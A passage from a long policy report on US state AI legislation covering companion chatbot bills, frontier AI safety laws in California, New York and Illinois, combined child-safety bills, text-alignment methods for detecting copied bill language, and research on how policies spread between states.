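Bagchi's argument is weaker where only actual knowledge or near certainty counts, because an operator that asks nothing is fairly safe and has little reason to check ages. The argument fits Tobin's proposed replacement much better. He wanted operators to be responsible for minors whom they "should reasonably know" about in the course of business, which gives operators a reason to look for them. He also suggested adding an explicit duty of age assurance, the general term for methods of establishing a user's age.

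Jaisimha offered Hawaii a definition that avoids most of the problem. An operator would "know" whatever its records already contained or implied about a user's age, including an age that the user mentions in a chat or that the company has inferred for advertising. The definition would not require the operator to collect new data. My AI's 13-year-old would probably count as a minor under this test if Snap had already put the child in a teenage advertising category. A company that had no information about its users would still have no extra duties to them, so the definition does not fully solve the problem for guests or new accounts. But it removes the privacy objection, and the industry letters in Hawaii's April file do not address the definition.

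Colorado's final act requires operators to use commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods to estimate users' ages, according to a fiscal note from the Colorado General Assembly (2026). A company can estimate age from behaviour without requiring identification, but it has to analyse conversations and will sometimes mistake adults for children. The word "commercially" also lets companies take cost into account. That differs from the act's better-known phrase "technically feasible", to which Cynthia Montoya had objected. Healthier Colorado (2026), a health advocacy group that defended the act, replied that technical feasibility depends only on whether a system is capable of something and leaves no room for economic excuses.

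The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that signed the letter on the CHAT Act, also opposes age verification. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) accepts that recent child suicides show a clear need for regulation, but objects to legislators borrowing ideas from social media bills, including age verification and vague definitions of harm.

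### Where the trade groups stood

Google's friendly tone was unusual in Hawaii, where most of the other industry witnesses were critical.

NetChoice, a trade association for online businesses, opposed the bill outright. But *Hawaii SB 3001 Testimony in Opposition* (Bos, 2026) called disclosure, crisis protocols and safeguards against sexual content for minors thoughtful ideas. It directed the group's criticism at the advertising and privacy rules that senators had added, which were the clauses closest to the companies' revenue. TechNet made nearly the same distinction a few days later, saying that the original bill had focused on transparency and safety, and that limits on targeted advertising and user profiling belonged in a general privacy law.

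| Organisation | Bill | Position | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Nebraska | Nebraska LB 1185 | Support | Clearer treatment of retail support bots |
| Greater Omaha Chamber | Nebraska LB 1185 | Support | Proportionate penalties that recognise good faith |
| TechNet | Hawaii SB 3001 | Concerns | No rules on data use or product design |
| NetChoice | Hawaii SB 3001 | Oppose | No advertising ban or added privacy rules |
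| CCIA | Hawaii SB 3001 | Oppose | Exemptions restored; only under-13s treated as minors |
| CTIA (wireless industry) | Hawaii SB 3001 | Oppose unless amended | Exemptions restored |
| Charter (broadband provider) | Hawaii SB 3001 | Comments | Four exemptions restored |

CCIA's age limit would have excluded Sewell Setzer, Juliana Peralta and Adam Raine from the protections for minors, since all three were 13 or older. The association justified the limit by citing the federal children's privacy law, which protects children under 13, and argued that a 16-year-old researching a school project needs wider access than a 7-year-old playing games. That is a much stronger reason to exempt teenagers from rules that restrict information than from rules against romantic role-play or manipulative rewards.

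At the April hearing, Google supported SB 3001, CCIA opposed it, and CTIA asked legislators not to advance it in its current form. All three asked legislators to restore the exemptions that the House had deleted, including the one for embedded features. In its letter, CTIA explained the need with examples such as billing questions and call routing, which a separate exemption for customer service already covered. Charter asked for the customer service exemption and three others, but not the one for embedded features, which covers My AI. A company concerned about its help desk could evidently do without that exemption.

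## Frontier AI safety bills and their drafters

State legislators also copy frontier AI safety bills, which address the danger that a highly capable model could help someone kill dozens of people or cause a billion dollars of damage. These bills typically require the few companies that train such models to report serious incidents to the state and to publish a safety framework, which explains how they test for severe risks and guard against them. California, New York and Illinois have enacted nearly the same text.

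### A veto and a lighter second attempt

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth group Encode Justice sponsored it. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass-casualty harms, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire an independent auditor every year. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic won some amendments, then wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous as the ones it covered.

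Wiener introduced SB 53 in 2025, keeping the computing threshold but leaving out the shutdown requirement, the audits and the duty of care. The law mainly requires developers to disclose what they do about severe risks and to follow their own published plans. Encode was again a sponsor, this time alongside the Secure AI Project, a small nonprofit that helps legislators write such bills. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

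The veto still influences debates elsewhere. Sean Owings, a Nebraska state employee speaking for himself, warned senators in February 2026 against copying a computing threshold that Newsom had rejected, according to the Nebraska Legislature's hearing transcript. He did not mention that Newsom had since signed a law with the same threshold.

### New York and Illinois adopt the California text

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, by Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul signed it in December on the condition that legislators amend it to be nearly identical to California's law, according to *Five AI trends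 in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). The amendment, S 8828, removed the ban and cut the maximum fines by 90%.

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The table draws largely on the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's comparison of the three acts, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

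| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Same |
| What they publish | Safety framework; a report on each new model | Same | Same, with the framework due from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
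| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None | Yes, with an anonymous channel inside the company |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

The three laws define catastrophic risk almost identically, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The model must also contribute in a particular way, such as by giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision or escaping its developer's control.

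Each company writes its own framework and sets its own risk thresholds. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the Senate, requires the framework to cover ten topics, including how the company protects unreleased models from theft and how it handles risks from models it uses only internally. A company that breaks its own framework faces a fine, so a cautious lawyer has a reason to keep the promises vague.

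The main addition in the Illinois bill is audits. The auditor gets unredacted documents, cannot have a financial interest in the company and cannot be paid based on the result. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. TechNet objected that auditors would make subjective judgements without a national standard to apply, according to Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped to shape the bill, said the auditor checks only whether a company followed its framework, so a company could pass while releasing a dangerous model.

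Dougherty also reported that New York requires a single audit, but Latham & Watkins (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine find no audit requirement there.

Illinois will accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard only if that standard requires audits at least as strict as its own. A weak federal rule would therefore help companies less in Illinois than in the other two states.

### Companies for and against

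OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315. Five senators, all Republicans, voted against it, and the House passed it unanimously. OpenAI had opposed similar bills in the past, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), a survey by Engine, which lobbies for start-ups. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told Illinois senators that the company would prefer federal rules but could accept matching state laws that "create a de facto national direction of travel". By then the bill had dropped nearly everything OpenAI had opposed in SB 1047 except the audits, and a company could meet most of three states' requirements with one set of paperwork.

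AI companies and investors also put money into elections. Leading the Future, a political committee, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In November it named Bores, who was running for Congress, as its first target. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a rival group that favours AI regulation. Brad Carson, a former congressman who helped start that effort, also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and defended Utah's bill in an ARI statement. Both committees try to influence policy through candidates, so their effect on any particular bill is hard to see.

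### Bills that join catastrophic risk to child safety

In 2026, legislators in four states added chatbot requirements to the frontier AI safety text, as Pluribus News reported in *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety*. The bills would require large developers to publish a plan for catastrophic risks and large chatbot companies to publish one for risks to children.

| State | Bill | Chatbot companies covered | Outcome |
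|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | HB 4705, SB 3261 | $25 million in revenue and a chatbot with a million monthly users | Not enacted; SB 315 passed without the child safety duties |
| Nebraska | LB 1083 | $25 million in revenue, as introduced | Postponed indefinitely on 17 April |
| Tennessee | HB 1898 | $25 million in revenue and a million monthly users, as amended | Passed the House 94 to 0; died in the Senate |
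| Utah | HB 286 | Frontier developers with $500 million in revenue and a chatbot with a million monthly users | No final House vote |

The Secure AI Project worked on bills in all four states. Its analyst Andrew Doris told Nebraska's committee that he had worked with the sponsor, Senator Tanya Storer, to develop LB 1083. He also appeared in Utah's launch announcement and briefed a state advisory council in Tennessee.

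Storer argued that the two risks "are not separate problems", because the models that could endanger the public also power the chatbots that children use. That is true of ChatGPT, but the two risks require different work, since testing whether a model helps with biological weapons reveals little about how a chatbot treats a lonely 14-year-old.

The combination also brought allies and some political cover. Seven people testified for LB 1083, and only Doris explained the dangers of AI-assisted hacking and biological weapons. The others, including a pediatrician and two members of Mothers Against Media Addiction, spoke mainly about children. Marion Miner of the Nebraska Catholic Conference said his organisation was weighing in primarily because of the child protection component. UCBJ's *Series of lawsuits has alleged that AI chatbots contributed to the deaths* (2026) reproduced the Tennessee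 sponsors' announcement, which described the deaths of Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer first and mentioned foreign hackers and biological weapons only in the last paragraph.

President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws made an exception for child safety, and both Storer and Doris argued that their bills qualified.

Supporters used polls that asked nearly the same question in three states. Support for requiring AI developers to adopt protocols that "manage critical risks and protect children" was 85% in Nebraska, 88% in Tennessee and 90% in Utah. Because the question combines the two aims, the results do not show how many voters cared about catastrophic risk. A separate Utah survey by the Sutherland Institute, a conservative think tank, found 87% in favour of some or heavy regulation of AI businesses, but 80% thought that monitoring a child's use of AI was mainly a job for parents.

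The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* has a drafting flaw. It imposes child safety duties on chatbot companies that train no frontier models, but it defines a child safety risk as one that arises when a frontier developer's model runs in a chatbot operated by that same developer. A company like Character Technologies could be large enough to need a plan but have no risk that meets the definition to put in it. Utah's bill has almost the same definition, but the wording works there because the bill applies only to frontier developers. That limit also means Utah's bill would almost certainly not have covered Character.AI.

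Illinois's HB 4705 also forbade companies to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk, much as New York's original RAISE Act did. Representative Daniel Didech, who introduced HB 4705, later sponsored SB 315 in the House. SB 315 keeps the earlier bill's audits but not its ban or chatbot duties. According to Steptoe, a separate companion chatbot bill, SB 3262, failed.

A Nebraska committee heard LB 1083 and Eliot Bostar's company-backed LB 1185 on the same afternoon. Nobody testified against LB 1083, and the attorney general's office supported it. Storer made it her priority bill, and it reached the floor calendar in March, but the legislature postponed it indefinitely on 17 April, according to LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026). The governor signed Bostar's provisions into law the same day. The Nebraska Legislature's *LR421* (2026) proposed a study of AI legislation in place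 of Storer's bill.

Doris said that the White House had reviewed Tennessee's HB 1898 and that legislators had included its feedback, according to StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026). Amendments raised the company size at which the duties applied and exempted customer service and video game chatbots, though it is unclear which changes came from the White House. The Computer & Communications Industry Association still opposed the bill as poorly tailored, in a letter from Mann (2026). Despite the changes, the bill did not pass. The Senate sent its version back to committee on 15 April, a day before the House vote, as LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026) shows.

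### Utah's HB 286

Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican and former Google employee, introduced HB 286 with support from the Secure AI Project and Encode, according to Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) combines California's 15-day deadline with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

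The bill's child safety half went further than Illinois's combined bill on incident reporting. Illinois's bill limited reports to death or bodily injury, but under HB 286 companies would also have had to report any incident in which a chatbot behaved in a way that, in a human, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing a child severe emotional distress. The libertarian Libertas Institute complained that HB 286 would be very hard to comply with. That is a fair criticism of the emotional distress clause, but a weaker one of the requirement to publish plans, since the largest developers already had to write most of those plans for California.

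A House committee recommended the bill unanimously, but House leaders cancelled a floor vote in early February because of unresolved questions, Deseret News (2026) reported. White House officials were meanwhile urging Fiefia to drop it. They spoke with him several times over about two weeks and offered no changes that would make the bill acceptable, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

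The White House made its pressure formal on 12 February with *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), a one-sentence memo that declared the administration "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill" and gave no legal reason. Mintz (2026), a law firm, contrasted the memo with the child safety exception in the December order. Adding a child protection plan evidently did not spare the rest of the bill from opposition.

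Utah's Republican leaders gave their own reasons for holding back. Senate Majority Leader Kirk Cullimore, who had sponsored most of the state's earlier AI laws, said that Utah should regulate consumer products and leave the underlying technology alone. House Speaker Mike Schultz said the bill "went well beyond protecting kids", Deseret News (2026) reported in March. As his complaint shows, when sponsors present a combined bill as child protection, its other half can look like overreach.

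Nine parents who blamed AI-driven platforms for their children's deaths or injuries asked the leaders to reconsider. Fiefia told Adam Raine's story on the House floor, but Majority Leader Casey Snider moved to "circle" the bill, or set it aside, and it never received a final vote, according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026).

The White House probably contributed to the bill's defeat, though how much is unclear from the dates. The cancelled vote might be a sign that House leaders had their own doubts, but officials may already have been lobbying Fiefia by then. Schultz preferred Fiefia's other bill, HB 438 on companion chatbots, and promised to move it forward. It passed the House 68 to 1 but fell three votes short in the Senate, according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*, so Utah passed neither bill.

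### How the two families differ

Chatbot bills are far more numerous than frontier AI bills. Early in 2026, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan found more than 60 bills centred on chatbots in 30 states, and frontier bills in only six. By September, twelve states had companion chatbot laws and three had comprehensive frontier laws. A looser count gives four states with frontier laws, because Connecticut's SB 5 also regulates frontier developers, according to Engine.

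Frontier bills and chatbot bills may, however, have similar odds of passing. In 2026, ten of the 37 states where legislators introduced chatbot bills passed their first companion chatbot law. Of the six states with frontier bills, only Illinois enacted one, and adding Connecticut makes two out of seven. These numbers are too small to show that frontier bills are harder to pass once introduced. The clearer difference is that fewer legislators introduce them.

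The frontier laws also regulate far fewer companies. Their main duties fall on a handful of firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while a chatbot law can cover any start-up that offers a companion app. A few large firms can negotiate over a single text more easily than hundreds of small ones, which may help explain why the three frontier laws are so alike. But at least part of the similarity is due to Governor Hochul, who made matching California's law a condition of signing New York's.

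Frontier bills have no named victims comparable to Sewell Setzer or Adam Raine, whose cases are associated with chatbot bills. Didech cited a mass shooting that he said AI had inspired and an attack on a water utility, though neither clearly meets his own law's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The sponsors in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah evidently thought victims mattered, since they combined frontier duties with child safety provisions and built their case around teenagers who had died. Their bills still failed, while Illinois enacted the frontier duties without the child safety provisions.

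## How researchers detect copied bill text

A reader can see that the frontier AI acts of California, New York and Illinois match by comparing them side by side. State legislatures consider roughly 70,000 bills a year, according to Data Science for Social Good's *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)*, which describes a search tool that a team of data scientists built in 2015. Nobody can compare that many by hand, so researchers use software to find the bills that share the most wording, and then read those. The software finds shared wording well, but it cannot determine how two bills came to share it.

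### From bill text to a score

Researchers usually start by deleting line numbers and page headers and splitting each bill into sentences or short sequences of words. Comparing every bill with every other in detail could take thousands of years of computing, so they first run a quick search for the most likely matches. Software then scores how similar each remaining pair is, and a person checks the pairs that score above a threshold the researchers set.

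The simplest similarity scores count the word sequences that two bills share. In *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislation*, Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp compared two congressional bills in detail only if they shared at least five different ten-word sequences. Unrelated drafters seldom write the same ten words in the same order, unless the words are a stock legal phrase. But this test misses copied text if a drafter has changed every tenth word, because no ten-word sequence remains intact.

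Local alignment can match two passages even when some of their words differ. Temple Smith and Michael Waterman published the method in 1981 to match genetic sequences. Applied to text, it lines up two passages word by word and adds points where the words agree. It subtracts points for a mismatch, where the words differ, and for a gap, where one passage has a word that the other lacks.

To find the best alignment, the software builds a table with one bill's words down the side and the other's across the top. The cell in row *i* and column *j* holds the best score of any shared passage that ends at those two words. That score is the largest of four numbers:

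- the score in cell (*i* − 1, *j* − 1), plus the points for a match or minus the penalty for a mismatch
- the score in cell (*i* − 1, *j*), minus the penalty for a gap
- the score in cell (*i*, *j* − 1), minus the penalty for a gap
- zero

Scores in the table never fall below zero, so a shared passage can begin anywhere. This lets the software find a single page of a lobbyist's text in a 900-page bill. The highest score marks the end of the best-matching passage, and the software traces back from there to its beginning.

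The Legislative Influence Detector used this method on more than 500,000 state bills and 2,400 pieces of model legislation. For each bill, it picked the 100 most similar documents and aligned only those, giving 2 points for a match and subtracting 1 for a mismatch or gap. The team found that scores over 100 gave a decent set of matches. The detector matched a 2015 Wisconsin bill banning most abortions after the 19th week with a 2012 Louisiana bill. The matched passages differed mainly in spelling mistakes and in details such as "16" for "sixteen".

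### A Nebraska clause in Idaho and South Dakota

The crisis protocol clause in Nebraska's company-backed LB 1185 is a good test of the method. It has 59 words in the version that the Nebraska Legislature published in January 2026, and the matching clause in the Idaho Legislature's *Conversational AI Safety Act* has 55. The table scores the pair with the detector's points, ignoring punctuation and counting "self-harm" as one word.

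| Part of the clause | Matching words | Mismatches and gaps | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "An operator" to "conversational" | 9 | 0 | 18 |
| Nebraska "artificial intelligence", Idaho "AI" | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| "service" to "suicidal ideation" | 9 | 0 | 18 |
| Nebraska "or self-harm", Idaho nothing | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| "that includes" to "response to" | 15 | 0 | 30 |
| Nebraska "the user", Idaho "users" | 0 | 2 | −2 |
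| "that refers" to "crisis services" | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| **Total** | **53** | **6** | **100** |

The total is 53 × 2 − 6 = 100, just short of the team's cutoff even though the clauses are nearly identical. A perfect copy would score only 118. In practice the software compares whole bills, so an alignment that continues into neighbouring clauses can score much higher. The cutoff therefore suits long passages better than single clauses.

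The score also does not reflect what the differences mean. Idaho's abbreviation "AI" and its omission of "or self-harm" each lower the score by 6 points, because two words that could have added 4 points subtract 2 instead. The abbreviation does not change the meaning, but because of the omission, Idaho's protocol does not have to cover a teenager who mentions cutting herself but not suicide.

The two clauses are also very similar by other measures. They share 17 sequences of ten words, well above the five that Wilkerson and colleagues required. Dividing the number of matching words in both clauses by their total number of words gives a rough similarity of (53 + 53) ÷ (59 + 55), or 93%.

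Paraphrasing lowers the score quickly, even when the basic duty stays nearly the same. The disclosure clauses from Nebraska, Idaho and South Dakota all require an operator to tell users that a chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Nebraska's 40-word clause would score 80 against itself. Idaho's shorter version has 24 matching words and five mismatches and gaps, so it scores 48 − 5 = 43. An amendment published by the South Dakota Legislature replaces "person" with "individual", "misled" with "led" and "shall" with "must". Its best alignment with Nebraska's clause has 17 matching words and nine mismatches and gaps, so it scores 34 − 9 = 25.

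California's SB 243 also requires a crisis referral and a notice to users who might be misled. A lawyer would count both requirements as ideas shared with LB 1185, but alignment measures only shared wording, so a low score between two bills does not show that their sponsors worked independently.

### How reliable the scores are

In *Text as Policy* (2018), Linder, Desmarais and colleagues applied local alignment to about 500,000 state bills from 2008 to 2015. They compared each bill with the 500 most similar ones, producing about 225 million alignments. Half of these scored 18 or less, and about 1.3 million scored over 100.

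They gave 3 points for a match and took away 2 for a mismatch and 3 for a gap. The detector's developers had found that these values worked best on 165 bills that experts had labelled by hand. With these points, Nebraska's and Idaho's crisis clauses would score 159 − 4 − 12 = 143. (Linder and colleagues also charged less for each further word in a long gap, which would raise the total slightly.)

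Legal boilerplate can inflate such scores. New Jersey's bills open with a formula that ends in "the State of New Jersey", and most of it could match the opening of a bill on any subject in another state. Linder and colleagues therefore compared the vocabulary of each matched passage with that of 1,000 matched passages chosen at random, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then reduced the score in proportion:

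adjusted score = raw score × (1 − average similarity to the random passages)

If the crisis clause had an average similarity of 0.3 to the random passages, its score would fall from 143 to about 100. This method needs no list of stock phrases, but it can lower the score of real policy wording that many states have copied.

To test the scores, the researchers took 1,000 bills from tables in which the National Conference of State Legislatures groups bills by subject. Most pairs that scored well above 100 came from the same table, so a high score was good evidence of a similar subject. But the software missed nearly all the other pairs from the same table, partly because two bills on one subject need not share any text. On a measure that combines false matches and missed pairs, where 1 is perfect, alignment reached 0.17, a simpler comparison of vocabulary 0.15, and random guessing 0.06. Alignment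 is useful for finding clear copies, but a count of high-scoring pairs will understate how often policies spread.

Human checks still matter. In *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills*, Kim, Griggs and colleagues (2021) asked people to sort 4,721 pairs of subsections from bills in Congress into five classes, from unrelated to identical. A language model had rated the pairs as very similar, but the readers judged 2,417 of them, just over half, to be unrelated. Kim and colleagues then trained models on these labels and on artificial examples, hoping to catch the paraphrases and reordered sentences that alignment misses. They warned that changing even one word can alter a policy, as when "tax credit" becomes "tax exemption".

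### "Copy, Paste, Legislate"

The best-known search for copied bills was *Copy, Paste, Legislate*, a 2019 investigation by USA TODAY, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom. The two newspapers collected nearly a million bills, almost all from 2010 to October 2018. A dozen statehouse reporters built a list of more than 2,100 model bills by searching interest groups' websites and news coverage and interviewing lobbyists and lawmakers.

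The software first reduced words to their roots, so that "walks" and "walked" counted as the same word. It then compared a model bill with a bill only if the two shared a keyword, such as "guns" or "abortion", and at least one run of six words. It gave each remaining pair a score of up to 100, based on the longest run of shared text, the number of shared runs of five or more words, and the number of shared runs of ten or more. The comparison took months on the equivalent of 150 computers.

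The newspapers counted only bills that scored 80 or higher and found at least 10,000, more than 2,100 of which had become law. They estimated that another 10,000 bills below the cutoff were probably copies too. The real number is likely higher still, because many groups never publish their model bills.

The Center for Public Integrity built a separate tool that looked for language recurring across states, without needing a list of model bills. It found such language in about 60,000 bills, according to Online Journalism Awards' *Copy, Paste, Legislate*. Reporters then traced some of the shared passages to their authors. For example, a reporter found that an industry group, Automotive Trade Association Executives, had written a bill on car dealers that had appeared in 11 states (National Press Foundation's *Tracking Copycat Bills*). This approach can uncover a model bill that nobody has published,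 but it also finds laws that legislators copied from one another.

The reporters also interviewed more than 50 sponsors of copied bills. Half knew that they had sponsored model legislation. Twenty did not know where their bill had come from or said they had written at least part of it, and five insisted the work was their own although several passages matched a model almost word for word. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania representative, was stunned to learn that he had sponsored 72 copied bills. He was the primary sponsor of only one and had joined the rest based on short memos that did not say who wrote the bills. Even a sponsor's honest denial is therefore weak evidence about where a text came from.

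### The ACLU and Brown University study

Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025), in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, applied similar methods to AI legislation. The researchers, from Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), collected 1,804 state and federal bills from January 2023 to mid-April 2025. They compared these with three model bills:

- the Online Civil Rights Act, by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law
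- a text that the human resources software company Workday reportedly wrote and promoted
- the Model State Artificial Intelligence Act, by the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which produces model bills for conservative legislators

The researchers split each text into sentences and ignored those with fewer than ten words. They scored the similarity of two sentences by how many insertions and deletions it would take to turn one into the other, and treated a score of 80% or more as a match. A bill counted as highly similar to a model bill if at least ten of the model bill's sentences had a match in it. The three model bills differed in length, so this threshold was stricter for the shorter ones.

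| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Where legislators introduced the similar bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | Congress 5; Illinois, Massachusetts and New York 2 each; Washington 1 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | Illinois 3; California 2; New York, Oklahoma, Rhode Island and Washington 1 each |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | Indiana, North Carolina, Texas and Utah 1 each |

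The researchers found only 25 matches across 1,804 bills. The closest pair they show is the Lawyers' Committee's model text and the federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, which the ACLU had endorsed. The federal bill follows the model text almost sentence by sentence but leaves out the part on data security.

In March 2024 the news site The Record reported that six state bills resembled Workday's text. Pham and colleagues largely confirmed this, but Connecticut's SB 2 fell below their threshold. They also found a bill that The Record had not listed, Oklahoma's HB 3835. They did not explain the Connecticut result. They analysed only the latest version of each bill, so amendments may have removed wording that the reporters saw in an earlier draft.

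Pham and colleagues suggest that news coverage and opposition may have contributed to the fall in Workday matches from five to one. But the 2025 figure covers less than four months, and a change of four bills could easily have other causes.

How researchers select and shorten bills also affects what copying they can find. Pham and colleagues excluded bills with "budget" or similar words in the title, which could have removed New York's first companion chatbot law because it passed inside a budget bill. They also cut 245 long bills down to the passages around AI keywords, keeping about a quarter of the words, so they may have missed copied text elsewhere in those bills.

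Their data end in April 2025, a month before New York enacted that law. The sample includes Minnesota's SF 1857, the bill to keep minors off recreational chatbots, but the researchers did not compare it with a model chatbot bill. The other large comparisons of state bills are older. The evidence that companion chatbot bills share text appears to come mainly from people reading them side by side, as Transformer did with the six company-backed bills.

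### What shared wording cannot settle

A high similarity score does not show which text came first. Pham and colleagues found three bills from 2023 that resemble the Workday model, which became public in March 2024. Workday may have shared it privately with legislators before then, or the model's drafters may have borrowed from the bills. The order is also unclear for the other two models. The Lawyers' Committee released its text in December 2023, so some of the four similar bills from that year could well be older. ALEC finished its model in August 2024, when most legislatures had already adjourned, so the two similar bills from 2024 may have come before it.

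Dates can rule out some explanations for matching text. Nebraska's LB 1185 had its first reading on 21 January 2026, and Idaho's S 1297 followed on 13 February, according to the Idaho Legislature's *2026 Legislation* (2026). Nebraska's sponsor cannot have copied the published Idaho bill. Idaho's drafters could have copied Nebraska's, or both states could have worked from a draft that neither published.

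Small differences between related texts help reveal a common source. The Idaho and South Dakota texts both use the term "conversational AI service", and both apply their rules for minors where an operator "knows or has" reasonable certainty of a user's age. Nebraska's text spells out "artificial intelligence" and puts the age test in its definition of a minor. The Idaho and South Dakota texts therefore look more closely related to each other than to Nebraska's, perhaps through a shared draft. This evidence is only suggestive, because a legislature's drafting office may change such wording to fit its house style.

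Burgess, Giraudy and Adar automated part of this reasoning in *Prototype Synthesis for Model Laws*. Their system, LobbyBack, groups bills that reuse the same text and reconstructs a standard version that could resemble an unpublished model bill. The reconstruction shows what a model bill might have said, but it cannot prove that one existed.

A bill can also have more than one source. The Idaho Legislature's *Senate Amendment to S.B. No. 1297* (2026) added an exemption for video game chatbots that do not discuss mental health or self-harm. California's SB 243 has a similar exemption, but LB 1185 had none when Bostar introduced it. A single similarity score for all of S 1297 would not show that its drafters may have borrowed from two families of bills.

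The hardest question is who supplied a text, and the best evidence is usually a document from outside the bill. *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse* compares nearly 1,000 leaked proposals from a leading business lobbying group with state legislation from 1995 to 2013. The leaks show that the group held the proposals, which comparing the bills alone could not show.

Emails can be even more direct evidence of copying. In March 2017, the office of Wisconsin's Assembly speaker, Robin Vos, sent the legislature's drafting staff a campus speech bill by the Goldwater Institute, a conservative think tank, and asked them to have it "drafted as stated", the Center for Public Integrity reported. Vos's bill copied the institute's text almost word for word.

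Some public documents cite their sources. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines the advice that 35 states and Puerto Rico have given schools. Some states reproduced model guidance from the nonprofit TeachAI almost word for word, and 78% of the documents cite it. Wisconsin acknowledges borrowing material from Washington. Bills seldom include such credits, so researchers have to look for the sources in hearing transcripts, testimony and sponsors' statements.

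For LB 1185, such records show that companies helped with the wording, but not who wrote the first version. A dated early draft or an email like the one from Vos's office could show who did, but neither has become public.

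## Which states adopt, and what diffusion research predicts

Comparing texts can show that Idaho and Nebraska enacted nearly the same crisis clause, but not why those two states acted in 2026 while Massachusetts and Florida did not. Political scientists have studied which states adopt new policies, and how soon, since the 1960s. Their theories only partly fit the companion chatbot laws. New York and California, two of the traditional leaders, again acted first, but bordering them made little difference, and the other adopting states acted before anyone could know whether the laws worked.

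### Leaders and followers

Walker (1969), in *The Diffusion of Innovations among the American States*, measured how quickly each state adopted new policies, using the adoption dates of 88 policies, from gasoline taxes to state arts councils. If a policy took 20 years to spread, a state that acted ten years after the first scored 0.5 on it. Walker averaged each state's scores and subtracted the result from 1, so a higher figure means earlier adoption. New York ranked first with 0.656, followed by Massachusetts and California, and Mississippi ranked last with 0.298. He left out Alaska and Hawaii because he lacked dates for them.

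The early adopters were mostly large, rich, urban and industrial states with better-staffed legislatures. Staffing and early adoption had a correlation of 0.63, where 1 would be a perfect match, but this fell to 0.11 once Walker accounted for manufacturing, urban population, total population and income. Good staffing may therefore have been mostly a result of being a large, rich state.

Walker argued that officials have too little time to weigh every option, so they reason by analogy and look for a state that has already dealt with the problem. They mostly look at states they consider comparable. Missouri's teachers' association, for instance, compared the state's school funding with that of Arkansas, Oklahoma and Nebraska, which made Missouri look generous, and played down the comparison with Illinois. Some legislators copied whole laws. Twenty states closely followed California's 1931 law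 on retail prices, and ten of them reproduced its two serious typographical errors.

Researchers have since tried to map which states follow which by looking across many policies for pairs in which one state regularly adopts soon after the other. They treat the earlier adopter as a source, but this is only an inference, since both states may be reacting to the same events. A sponsor's own account is better evidence. Sean Camacho said that Colorado's chatbot bill drew on laws from California, Maine and New York, none of which borders Colorado.

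### Adoption as a yearly probability

Walker's scores describe a state's general habits. They cannot give the chance that a particular state will adopt a particular policy next year. Berry and Berry (1990), in *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations*, addressed that question with event history analysis, a method that other fields use to study events such as deaths and job changes. The method follows each state year by year until it adopts the policy, and then drops it from the data. The quantity to explain is the hazard rate, the probability that a state adopts in a given year if it has not done so already:

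P(i, t) = Φ(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + cN)

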